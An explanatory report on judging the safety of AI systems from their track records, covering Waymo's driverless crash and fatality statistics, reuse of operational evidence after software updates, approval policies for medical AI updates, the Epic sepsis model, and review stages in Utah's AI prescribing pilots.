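The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, compared Waymo with human drivers from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, and 81% fewer injury crashes. To allow for unreported human crashes, Teoh and colleagues removed the Waymo crashes they judged too minor to report, rather than raising the human figure.

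That left 64 driverless Waymo crashes, or 1.28 per million miles. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* gives the human rate as 4.06, which would mean about 203 crashes over the same distance. Allowing for chance in Waymo's count, the reduction is between 60% and 76%. The reduction also depends on the researchers' judgment about which crashes people would report. If they had kept twice as many Waymo crashes, it would have been 37%.

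The results varied widely between cities. Waymo had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where it had driven relatively few miles. The Austin figure is too uncertain to show that the cars were worse there. Waymo's later data for Austin show 84% fewer injury crashes over 21 million miles, but they measure a different outcome.

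San Francisco is harder to explain, because Waymo's own analysis shows a 90% reduction in injury crashes there. Waymo says California's police records miss many crashes that cause only property damage. That would make human drivers in San Francisco look safer than they are, but it should have the same effect in Los Angeles. Waymo's advantage in San Francisco may be larger for crashes that injure people than for minor ones.

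IIHS analyzed the data independently, but Waymo supplied the mileage and wrote the crash reports. Two of the study's authors had also earlier written a checklist for such studies with Waymo employees. Still, Waymo's injury rate would match the human benchmark only if the company had driven less than a fifth of the distance it claims.

### What the crash reports leave out

According to Quartz, critics also object that Waymo drives only on urban roads it has mapped in advance, and that severe crashes are too rare to support firm conclusions. The first objection limits the results to roads like those but doesn't weaken them there. The second holds for deaths but less so for serious injuries, where even the upper end of the interval is far below the human rate.

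The comparison also counts only crashes in which something hits the Waymo. In October 2025, a Waymo that wasn't qualified for freeways entered one near the Golden Gate Bridge by mistake and stopped in a traffic lane. An SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Nothing touched the robotaxi, so Waymo's method would leave out the crash even though the robotaxi helped cause it.

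Human crash data have the same gap, but uncertainty about what to do next rarely makes a human driver stop on a freeway, so the omission probably favors robotaxis, though the effect appears small so far. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 driverless Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or inflated an airbag, and something hit the Waymo in all but two of them.

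In 48 of the 78 crashes, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Only one crash involved a moving Waymo that hit someone and might have been partly responsible. In that crash, the car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica after braking from 17 miles per hour to 6.

This pattern also appears in Waymo's own figures. Its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than the human benchmark, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Other drivers cause most of the remaining rear-end crashes, but Waymo might be able to prevent some by braking less suddenly and choosing better places to stop.

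It is risky to use these reports to decide who caused a crash, because the companies write them. Jang identified 26 crashes in which the points of contact showed that the driverless car had struck the other vehicle. A language model given only the companies' descriptions identified seven of the 26. The descriptions also omitted the airbag in 18% of crashes where one had inflated. Waymo's main comparison avoids part of this problem by including crashes regardless of fault.

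### Deaths

Reyes (2026), in *Has a Waymo Car Ever Caused a Fatal Accident?*, counts three fatal crashes involving Waymos through August 2026. The first was a multi-vehicle collision in San Francisco in January 2025. In the second, a motorcycle in Tempe hit the corner of a Waymo that was slowing to turn, and another vehicle then hit the rider. In the third, an SUV in Dallas struck a pedestrian and threw him into the opposite lane, where he made contact with an empty Waymo. Nobody has established that a Waymo caused any of these deaths.

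Leaving these crashes out of Waymo's record because someone else caused them would be unfair, since the human death rate also includes people who died through someone else's mistake. A fair comparison would have to remove such crashes from both.

The US has had about 1.1 to 1.4 road deaths per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). At that rate, three to four deaths would be expected over 271.3 million miles. Waymo had two fatal crashes over that distance, not counting the Dallas crash, which happened after June. A fleet with the national rate would do at least this well by chance between 27% and 42% of the time.

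The 95% interval for Waymo's fatal crash rate runs from 0.09 to 2.7 per 100 million miles. The true rate could be anywhere from less than a tenth of the national death rate to about twice that rate. Waymo has driven nearly the 275 million miles required by a test that allows no deaths, but it can't pass that test because its vehicles have been in two fatal crashes.

The national rate is also only a rough benchmark. It counts deaths instead of vehicles in fatal crashes, and it includes rural roads and freeways. *High-resolution urban fatal crash rate benchmarks for automated driving system assessment* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues) calculates local rates for the 50 most populous US urban areas, which would allow a fairer test. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to detect a difference. Kalra and Paddock earlier estimated that a fleet with half the human death rate needs about 1.8 billion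 miles to show it is safer. Waymo would take more than seven years to reach that distance at 4 million miles a week, although its fleet is growing.

The record does not support applying the 95% reduction in serious crashes to deaths. Waymo's serious category includes deaths, so both fatal crashes before July 2026 should be among its three serious crashes. Human drivers would have had only three or four deaths in about 58 such crashes. Three crashes are far too few to show that Waymo's serious crashes are unusually deadly.

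Simulations also provide some evidence. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in the place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is a good reason to expect fewer deaths from speeding, drinking and distraction. But a simulation of human crashes can't show fatal mistakes that only a machine would make, or failures that affect the whole fleet at once.

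### Why other companies can't borrow the record

May Mobility runs a much smaller service, and its crash reports include cars with a human safety driver. In January 2026, one of its safety drivers in Atlanta fell asleep with his hand on the steering wheel. This prevented the car from steering, and it hit a fire hydrant. A car with nobody behind the wheel would not have crashed in that way, but safety drivers may also have prevented crashes that the software would have caused.

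Supervised miles therefore measure how well a person and a machine drive together. They might make the software look better or worse than it is, and the number of crashes alone isn't enough to tell which. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that supervised test cars in San Francisco crashed about as often as human drivers, but this is little evidence of how those cars would have done without a supervising driver. The IIHS researchers separated Waymo's supervised crashes from its driverless record. These made up 25 of its 89 police-reportable crashes.

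Driverless miles from different companies shouldn't be pooled either. Suppose a newcomer had two serious crashes in its first million driverless miles, a rate about ten times that of human drivers. Combining its record with Waymo's would give five serious crashes in 272.3 million miles, which is still 91% below the human rate, so a regulator who looked only at the combined figure would miss the newcomer's high crash rate.

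Most companies don't publish enough information for a separate calculation of their crash rates. IIHS found that only Waymo released its driverless mileage. Tesla removes the description of what happened from its public crash reports. The Chinese service Apollo Go announced more than 118 million driverless miles in February 2026, but the Chinese government doesn't publish crash data.

Even sorting crashes by whether anyone was driving can give misleading results. In federal reports, Waymo lists the driver of its driverless cars as "None", while Cruise listed a remote operator. Jang found that selecting only "None" for 2021 to 2024 returned 455 Waymo crashes and one from all other companies combined.

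### Which relaxations the record could justify

The strongest case is for letting Waymo run more driverless cars on surface streets in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Waymo would easily meet a standard set at the human rate of serious crashes. With three such crashes, it could meet a standard as strict as one-seventh of the human rate at 95% confidence, but not one-tenth. With ten, it would still meet a standard of one-third of the human rate. A regulator could therefore reduce the safety margin in these cities without accepting more harm per mile.

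The evidence is weaker in Austin and Atlanta. Waymo has clearly had fewer injury crashes than human drivers in both cities, which might justify gradual growth. But a fleet no safer than human drivers would have about a 15% chance of matching Atlanta's record of no serious crashes, so a regulator who requires direct evidence on serious injuries should wait for more miles there. Driving on freeways and in snow needs separate evidence.

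The record does not justify a weaker standard for deaths. A regulator that requires statistical proof that Waymo reduces deaths should keep the current bar. If a regulator instead allows expansion based on fewer serious injuries, it should say openly that the effect on deaths is still an inference.

The record also gives no reason to relax reporting, since nobody could check Waymo's performance without it. In June 2025, NHTSA stopped requiring companies to report some crashes that cause no injuries and less than $1,000 of damage. The change reduces paperwork but makes it impossible to compare total crash counts with those from earlier years. IIHS president David Harkey says the present system isn't good enough to continuously monitor a large-scale expansion.

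Other companies need their own records. Measured against the average human crash rate in Waymo's benchmark, a newcomer could show that it was no worse than human drivers after about 800,000 driverless miles without an injury crash, or about 14 million without a serious one. The injury-crash test is short enough for a small fleet, but a company as safe as Waymo would fail it about 40% of the time. A newcomer's regulator should therefore choose in advance a longer test that allows a few injury crashes.

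## Whether old experience still counts after an update or a move

A track record covers particular versions of a system under particular operating conditions. If Waymo changes its software or starts driving in snow, its regulators have to decide how much weight to give its past miles.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) describes current practice as often "all-or-nothing", meaning that after an update or a move, either all the old miles still count or the count restarts from zero. Counting them all is risky because even a small change occasionally makes a system much less reliable.

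Resetting the record to zero after an update or a move wastes good evidence and may make safety impossible to prove. A new operator needs to drive 14 million miles without a serious crash to show that it matches the human benchmark. If it drove two million miles a month, updated its software monthly and lost its record each time, it would never reach that total. It would also have a reason to delay safety fixes.

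### A sound record that didn't apply

The first Ariane 5, a European rocket, veered off course and broke up on June 4, 1996, about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to navigation software carried over from Ariane 4, which had flown without this failure.

One routine in that software aligned the navigation system before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. It converted a number related to the rocket's horizontal velocity into a 16-bit format, which can't hold values above 32,767. Ariane 4 never gained enough horizontal velocity in those seconds to reach the limit. Ariane 5 gained it five times as quickly, so the number overflowed and the navigation computer shut down. The backup computer ran the same software and had shut down a fraction of a second earlier.

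Ariane 5 didn't need the routine after lift-off. The board presumed that engineers had kept it because they thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4. More Ariane 4 flights would not have revealed the fault, because none of them could have produced the number that caused the failure. A ground test using Ariane 5's planned trajectory would have exposed the fault, but nobody ran one. The project partners had also agreed to leave that trajectory out of the navigation system's specification.

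Engineers can avoid this mistake by checking whether the new conditions produce inputs that the old ones never did. The check is fairly easy when the input is a single number, such as velocity, but much harder when the inputs include a driverless car's camera images of the street.

### What "proven in use" requires

Safety standards allow engineers to rely on a component's history if it is "proven in use". The conditions are strict. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, explain that the international standard IEC 61508 accepts past experience only from an identical system under identical conditions of use. The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) lists the minimum evidence, which includes:

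- recorded hours of use
- failure data that separate dangerous failures from safe ones
- records of every software revision
- evidence that the old and new applications are clearly comparable

Nuclear regulators and their technical advisers from nine countries have agreed on similar rules. *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software, 2026) requires a plant operator to show that the software performs the same functions as before and receives the same range of inputs at the same rates. The operator must also show that the data include every fault that matters for safety. Even then, regulators treat the experience like extra test results and never accept it as sufficient by itself.

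Ariane 4's record would have failed the test on inputs, but so would the record of almost any driverless car that moved to a new city or received a software update. Salako and colleagues think it reasonable to object that the identical-system rule is "too Draconian", because small changes rarely cause a drastic loss of reliability.

Detailed records let a company discard only the evidence that no longer applies. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* gives an example in which engineers label each decision with the software version and the driving conditions, such as dry city streets by day within a narrow speed range. If the company later changed how the car drives at night, it could still argue for keeping the daytime record.

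### Counting part of the old record

An assessor can estimate how likely the new situation is to be no worse than the old one, and give the old evidence partial weight accordingly. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao do this with conservative Bayesian inference. In their example, a driverless car has operated in a city through autumn and winter and will now operate there in spring and summer with the same software. Difficult scenarios, such as driving in rain or poor visibility, make up 14% of the total in winter and 9% in summer.

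The assessor wants to know whether the car fails in at most one summer scenario per 1,000, and starts with three beliefs:

- 80% confidence that the winter failure rate is at most one in 10,000
- 80% confidence that the summer failure rate is at most one in 10,000
- 90% confidence that the summer rate is no higher than the winter rate

Under the most pessimistic assumptions that fit these beliefs, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues find that 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. A winter scenario therefore counts about an eighth as much as a summer one, even though the assessor is fairly sure that summer is no harder than winter.

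A formula from Salako and colleagues gives a similar answer. With the same beliefs, 1,000 winter scenarios raise the assessor's confidence from 80% to 82%, the same increase that about 160 summer scenarios would give. A thousand summer scenarios would raise it to 91%.

The 2026 paper also reports that adding 1,000 winter scenarios to the car's existing 200 summer ones raises confidence from 84.4% to 89.9%. This is hard to reconcile with its other result, because 120 extra summer scenarios would add only about 1.5 percentage points. The formula gives a rise from 83% to 85%, so the exchange rate between winter and summer scenarios is probably a better guide than the reported percentages.

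### Why the benefit levels off

The car could be unsafe in summer because it is unsafe all year, or because it is safe in winter but worse in summer. A long winter record makes the first possibility very unlikely, but it can't remove the 10% doubt about whether summer is worse.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle*, calculate how much a record from old conditions can count in new ones. They assume an assessor who is 90% confident that the new conditions are no worse, however safe the old ones turn out to be. Without any summer driving, this assessor's confidence in the vehicle's summer safety can never exceed 90%, no matter how long the winter record is. By their formula, reaching 95% would take about 830 failure-free summer scenarios even with an endless winter record, roughly half the 1,730 or so needed with no winter record.

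A move between cities gives similar results. In an example from Salako and colleagues, a company is 90% confident that its car is at least 100 times safer than human drivers in each of two cities. Without a record from the first city, it needs about 76 million miles without a death in the second to be 95% confident that the car is at least as safe there as human drivers. If it is also 95% confident that the second city is no more dangerous for the car, their formula shows that 460 million miles without a death in the first city would reduce the requirement in the second to about 17 million, or one new mile saved for every eight old ones. If the company were only 80% confident that the second city was no worse, the old miles wouldn't reduce the requirement.

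More good evidence can even lower the assessor's confidence. In the winter example, the assessor gave an overall 90% chance that summer was no worse than winter, but didn't say whether that chance depended on how safe winter was. A pessimist can then assume that if the car is almost perfect in winter, it misses the target in summer. Under Salako and colleagues' formula, confidence without any summer driving peaks at 83% after about 2,200 winter scenarios and falls to 72% after 10,000.

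Salako and colleagues expect readers to object to this, because experience rarely supports such a belief. One explanation is that the assessor has left out a belief that the evidence does support. An assessor with good reason to think that summer is no worse than winter, however safe winter is, should state that belief, which removes the problem.

### Changes to the system itself

The same method works for a new version of a system, but the result depends on the reason for believing the new version is no worse. Suppose engineers add an independent safety monitor that can stop the car but can't otherwise interfere. Unless the design contains a mistake, the new car fails dangerously only where the old one would have. This supports the stronger belief that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, however safe the old one was.

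The case for counting the old system's record is weaker if the developer has written a replacement from scratch using better methods. Such replacements may usually be more reliable, but this one could be an exception, or the old system could have been unusually good.

Fixing a known fault removes some failures but occasionally introduces others. Salako and colleagues would base confidence in a fix on how often similar fixes have reduced reliability. If five of a company's last 100 fixes did so, it should be no more than about 95% confident that the next one won't. Retraining a machine-learning model is harder to judge this way because it can change the system's behavior in situations the developer never meant to affect.

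### How small losses accumulate

Regulators often approve an update if it is "no worse" than the last version, allowing a small margin because no test is perfectly precise. Suppose a medical AI is right in 95% of cases, and a regulator accepts any update that is at most one percentage point less accurate than the previous version. Ten updates that each lose a full point would all pass, leaving the AI right in 85% of cases and tripling its error rate from 5% to 15%. If the regulator had compared each update with the original version, it would have rejected any that scored below 94%.

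A one-percentage-point margin is also much too wide for rare failures. An update that raised the rate of dangerous errors from 0.1% to 1.1% would pass, even though those errors had become 11 times as common.

Drug researchers use the term "bio-creep" for the gradual decline that can occur when each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied it in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, after US regulators proposed letting companies update medical AI under a plan agreed in advance. They simulated a diagnostic AI and measured its sensitivity (the share of sick patients it identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). An update could lose up to five percentage points on one measure if it improved the other.

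In one simulation, the developer's proposals slowly got worse. Each lost 2.5 points on one measure and gained 1.25 on the other, alternating between the two. In another, the proposals improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. The AI's final sensitivity depended on which earlier versions each update had to match:

| Approval policy | Final sensitivity, slow decline | Final sensitivity, ups and downs |
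| --- | --- | --- |
| No updates | 79% | 70% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 72% | 80% |
| Compare with the first version | 78% | 75% |
| Compare with every approved version | 78% | 80% |

In the first simulation, comparing each update only with the last approved version let through about nine updates, and sensitivity fell by seven points and specificity by about the same amount. Comparing only with the first version prevented this decline but did badly in the second simulation, because the AI had by then improved so much that an update much worse than the current version could still beat the original.

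Only the last policy did well in both. It also limits mistakes from repeated testing. If a test wrongly passes 5% of bad updates, a developer who submits ten bad ones has a 40% chance of getting at least one approved. Feng and colleagues therefore make the tests strict enough that the expected number of bad approvals stays below 0.2 in any window of 15 rounds. In a variant of the policy, a developer who proves that a version is clearly better earns more room for later approvals.

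These safeguards slightly delay good updates. When the developer's proposals improved quickly, sensitivity averaged 75% over the whole simulation with them, compared with 77% when updates only had to match the last version. Sensitivity ended at about 80% under both policies. Refusing all updates would have left it at the original version's 68%.

The safeguards also assume that the patients stay much the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that the limit on errors no longer holds if the data change over time. Feng and colleagues tested this by alternating whether the old or new version performed better. Sensitivity averaged 69% under their policy, compared with 71% without updates. They suggest that experts could do a full review every couple of years and let an automatic policy handle the updates in between.

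Doubt accumulates over successive updates, even if every approval was reasonable. If an assessor is 95% confident that each update left the system no worse, and the updates are independent, there is only a 60% chance that none of ten updates made it worse. This matters most for AI agents, since developers may replace the underlying model several times a year. Testing the current version directly against the original bar avoids relying on every earlier approval, at least for failures common enough to show up in a test.

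## Medical AI after approval: what surveillance detects and when review can be reduced

Medical regulators rely on post-market surveillance to find failures too rare to show up in tests. This means collecting and analyzing safety and performance data after a product is on sale. It works best for devices such as pumps and implants, whose failures people tend to notice. But if an AI overlooks a tumor on a scan, there may be no sign that anything went wrong.

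### How regulators hear about problems

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relies heavily on reports from manufacturers, who must report any death or serious injury that their device may have caused or contributed to, usually within 30 days. The same applies to a malfunction that would likely cause such harm if it happened again. Hospitals have ten working days to report deaths and serious injuries. Doctors and patients can report problems voluntarily.

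A manufacturer that finds a fault may recall the device. For software, this often means sending a correction or a warning while hospitals keep using the product. The FDA can require studies after approval, but mostly for the highest-risk devices. Most medical AI reaches the US market through a quicker route for products similar to ones already on sale, and that route usually does not require these studies.

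Since 2022, US law has let manufacturers agree with the FDA on a plan for future updates. The plan describes the intended changes, the tests each one must pass and the risks it might create. An update that follows the plan needs no new application. This makes it easier to fix faults, but passing the planned tests doesn't show how the updated product performs in hospitals.

In September 2025, the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including which measures to track, where the data should come from and what change in performance should trigger a response. The comment period closed on December 1, 2025. The request imposed no new duties. In January 2026, the agency loosened its policy on software that advises doctors, so some products that give a single recommendation can now avoid its review. Software that the FDA doesn't regulate as a device is also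 outside its reporting system for devices.

EU law requires manufacturers to look for problems as well as report them. Under the Medical Device Regulation, in force for new devices since May 2021, every manufacturer must have a plan for collecting data on its device in use. It has 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 if someone has died and 2 if there is a serious threat to public health. It must update a safety report at least every two years for medium-risk devices and every year for higher-risk ones. It must also report a significant rise in minor incidents, which it can detect only if it knows how much people use the device.

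The EU's AI Act also requires high-risk AI to be monitored throughout its life and to log events automatically. These logs could show how many times a system was used, which incident reports don't. But these rules don't yet apply to AI in medical devices. The Act originally set their start date for August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it until August 2028.

### What recalls and reports have found

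*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., 2025) examined 950 devices that the FDA had authorized by November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them a total of 182 times. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization, and the most common cause was a wrong diagnosis or measurement.

The early recalls are a good reason to watch a new device most closely in its first year. But the other 890 devices may not all be sound. A manufacturer recalls a device only after someone notices a fault, and someone is more likely to notice if many hospitals use the device. A rarely used device could have the same fault as a recalled one and not be recalled.

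Event reports are even more uneven. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic and colleagues (2025) linked 943 reports to a set of 823 AI devices cleared between 2010 and 2023. Fewer than five devices accounted for nearly all of the reports, so most devices had none.

The reports also often leave out what an investigator would need to know. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (Handley et al., 2024) reviewed 429 reports about devices that use AI. It found that 108 described problems that might be related to the AI, and another 148 contained too little information to tell.

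### Why a quiet record may mean little

An event report records a failure that someone noticed, but not how many times the device was used. Ten reports could come from ten thousand uses or from ten million. The FDA warns that its database can't show how often problems occur.

People also report only some of the harm that occurs. Suppose 3,000 patients use a device and nobody reports a serious injury. If people reported every serious injury, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the injury rate at one in 1,000. If they reported only one in ten, the limit would be one in 100.

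Missed diagnoses are harder to detect than false alarms, because a doctor can examine the patient and reject a false alarm, but nobody may look again at a scan the AI called normal. To measure how often the AI misses a diagnosis, a hospital has to ask specialists to reread a random sample of those scans.

Some errors take years to become apparent. Suppose an AI has read 1,000 scans a month for three years, and a missed cancer usually causes symptoms within two years. Only the first 12,000 of its 36,000 scans are at least two years old. If no missed cancers have appeared among those 12,000, the upper confidence bound on the rate of missed cancers is one in 4,000, not the one in 12,000 calculated from all 36,000 scans. If the manufacturer updated the software six months ago, all the scans read by the current version are too recent to include.

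Treatment can also change the outcome that a model predicted. Suppose a model warns of a dangerous infection in 1,000 patients, 200 of whom would develop it without treatment, and doctors who act on the warnings prevent half of those cases. The hospital's records then show 100 infections among 1,000 warnings, so the model appears to be right 10% of the time instead of 20%. More effective treatment would make it look even less accurate. If the manufacturer retrained the model on those records, the patients whose infections doctors prevented would be counted as never having been at risk.

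Hospitals can avoid this at first by running a model silently, recording its predictions without showing them to staff. Once doctors see the predictions, a fair test needs a comparison group of similar patients whose doctors don't see them.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment can save lives. Epic, a major US supplier of electronic health records, developed a model to warn hospital staff about patients likely to develop sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals had adopted the model before Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*.

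Researchers applied the model to 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. At the alert threshold they tested, it would have raised an alert in 6,971 stays, or 18%. Only 843 of those patients, about one in eight, had sepsis. The model missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67%. It did identify 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, so it could have helped some of them get treated sooner.

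A common measure of such models is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than one without it. Random scores would give 50%. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but the Michigan researchers found 63%.

Incident reports would probably not have revealed this, because each of the 1,709 missed cases would have looked like an ordinary case of sepsis, which doctors know is hard to spot. The FDA had not reviewed the model. Researchers found the problem because they had the scores and outcomes of every patient, including those who triggered no alert.

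Epic disputed the findings, but the health news site STAT reported in 2022 that the company had overhauled the model. Epic changed its definition of when sepsis begins and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it.

A later Michigan study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024), analyzed 77,582 hospital stays to test whether the original model could identify sepsis that doctors didn't already suspect. The model scored 62% when the researchers included all predictions made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. The score fell to 47%, slightly worse than chance, when they excluded predictions made after doctors had begun testing or treating the patient for it. Much of the model's apparent predictive ability seems to have come from the doctors' own actions.

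### How review steps down in Utah

Utah's prescribing pilots avoid some of these problems at first, because doctors check every case and know how many there are. In October 2026, the state began a pilot in which an AI from the startup Nolla Health writes new prescriptions for acne. Patients answer health questions and upload photographs of their faces, and the AI chooses from a list of approved topical treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review.

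ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) sets out the stages in terms of patient numbers. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe the state's terms for AI prescribing pilots of this kind, which are stricter in some respects:

| Stage | ASCO AI in Oncology | Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
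| 1 | A physician approves every prescription for 100 patients | Two independent physicians approve every prescription |
| 2 | A physician reviews prescriptions afterward, every day, for 500 patients | Physicians review prescriptions afterward, every week |
| 3 | Physicians review a sample every week | Physicians audit at least 10% every month, plus any reported harm or disagreement |

Under the state's terms, the AI can leave the first stage only if it has treated enough patients, physicians have agreed with it in at least 95% of cases, and it has never missed a "hard stop". A hard stop is a rule that blocks patients such as minors, pregnant women and people with severe acne. The state expects this record to cover "hundreds of cases", which 100 patients could supply only if many of them received several prescriptions.

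How much the 95% bar can prove depends heavily on the number of cases. An AI that physicians would agree with 93% of the time in the long run has about a 29% chance of reaching 95% over 100 cases, but only about a 10% chance over 300. Nolla says clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations in real cases, so its margin above the bar is small.

The AI and the physicians may also make the same mistake if they all judge a case from the same misleading photographs or answers. A second physician can catch errors that the first overlooks. If each independently missed one error in ten, both would miss only one in 100. But a second physician can't supply information that the patient left out.

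It is also unclear whether federal surveillance covers the pilot. Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises the question of whether the system is a medical device that needs FDA review. The state's agreement with Nolla may therefore determine most of what anyone learns about the AI's performance.

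### What the renewal pilot has found

More results are available from the earlier pilot, in which Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a physician. Physicians disagreed with 9% of the recommended renewals, wanting more information, such as a laboratory result. They considered 31% of the referrals overcautious.

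Out of every 100 requests, physicians would therefore have wanted more information for six or seven that the AI recommended renewing, and would have considered about nine referrals unnecessary. An unnecessary referral takes some of a physician's time, but once the first stage ends, the AI can send a renewal to the pharmacy before a physician has seen it.

About three months into the pilot, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the company rated its disagreements with physicians as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the state concluded that its safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely.

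These results come from a small number of cases, and the reviewing physicians worked for Doctronic. The state has since begun an independent review. The absence of reported incidents is also weak evidence, because physicians were still checking every renewal. Under the Utah Department of Commerce agreement, the company must report any adverse health outcome "of which Participant becomes aware", but a patient who went to a local hospital with a side effect might never tell Doctronic.

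Physicians also based their judgments on the information that the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new kidney problem, the AI and the physician might both approve a drug that had become unsafe, and comparing their decisions wouldn't reveal the omission. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) considered whether the pilot should depend on access to patients' existing health records. The state's later list of improvements to the pilot includes better requirements for these records, which would help with such omissions.

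The state has also changed what Doctronic must do to leave the first stage. Originally, it needed only 250 cases across its whole list of about 190 drugs, so a typical drug might have appeared only once or twice. Now it needs 250 prescriptions for each group of drugs, and the state must still approve the move. The list has at least nine broad classes, including heart drugs, diabetes drugs and antidepressants. If the groups followed those classes, Doctronic would need at least 2,250 prescriptions to move the whole list forward.

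This bar is stricter and better, because a good record with allergy tablets is little evidence about blood thinners. The state also removed butalbital, a sedative in some headache medicines, and flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that can itself cause dangerous rhythms.

### What the first few hundred patients can prove

If the first 100 acne patients each receive one prescription and physicians find no serious errors, the 95% upper confidence bound on the serious error rate is about 3%. If they still have found none after 500 patients, the bound is about 0.6%. If physicians recognize only half of the serious errors, the bounds double to about 6% and 1.2%.

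An AI that made a serious error in 1% of cases would have a 37% chance of making none in the first 100 patients, and less than a 1% chance of making none in 500. The second stage therefore provides much better evidence than the first, although at that stage patients receive their prescriptions before a physician checks them. If the true rate were one in 1,000, the chance of seeing no serious errors in 500 patients would still be about 61%.

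Nolla's adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the company had tested more than 10,000 cases before launch (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*). Those tests could justify considerable confidence at launch if the patients in them resembled those who now use the service.

The pilot protects patients mainly by limiting the harm the AI can do. The AI can't prescribe pills, including isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes severe birth defects. Patients can usually stop using a cream easily if it irritates their skin. A possible error rate of 3% may be tolerable when the likely harm is a rash, but not when it is a dangerous heart rhythm. Fadul hopes the program can eventually include patients from the age of 13, and Nolla is exploring birth control prescriptions. The acne record would provide little evidence about how safely the AI could prescribe contraceptives, because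 the AI would have to recognize different dangers, such as a high risk of blood clots.

### What a weekly sample would catch

Once physicians check only a sample, the chance of finding an error depends on the size of the sample. If a fraction p of prescriptions contain an error, the chance of finding at least one in a random sample of n is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The table assumes that the reviewer recognizes every error in the sample:

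| Prescriptions checked each week | Chance of finding an error in one week, if 5% have one | If 1% have one | If 0.1% have one | Weeks for a 95% chance, if 1% have one | Weeks for a 95% chance, if 0.1% have one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 1% | 30 | 300 |
| 20 | 64% | 18% | 2% | 15 | 150 |
| 50 | 92% | 39% | 5% | 6 | 60 |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 10% | 3 | 30 |

A sample of 20 cases a week would quickly reveal an AI that made errors in one case out of 20. If the error rate were one in 1,000, reviewers would need nearly three years to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, but the acne pilot lasts only one year.

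Auditing a fixed percentage of prescriptions provides the least evidence when a service is small. A monthly audit of 10% covers 20 prescriptions if the AI writes 200 a month, and 300 if it writes 3,000. If 1% of prescriptions contain an error, the smaller audit has about an 18% chance of finding at least one, and the larger audit about 95%. A regulator could also set a minimum number of prescriptions to audit, and require physicians to check every prescription until the service is large enough to meet that minimum.

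Physicians can also find more errors with the same number of reviews if they concentrate on riskier cases, such as those of patients who take several drugs or give conflicting answers. They would still need to check some ordinary cases at random, since the AI may fail in cases that nobody considered risky. To estimate the overall error rate, they would need to weight each reviewed case according to how likely it was to be selected.

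### How reducing review removes evidence

To tell whether an AI has become worse, a regulator needs enough reviewed cases to compare the AI's current error rate with its earlier one. A single error doesn't show a decline, and physicians review far fewer cases once they check only a sample.

Suppose an AI writes 200 prescriptions a week and 1% contain a significant error. A software update then raises the rate to 3%. The state has decided to restore full review if physicians find five or more errors in 200 cases. Physicians would find that many errors 72% of the time at the new rate, compared with about 5% of the time by chance at the old rate.

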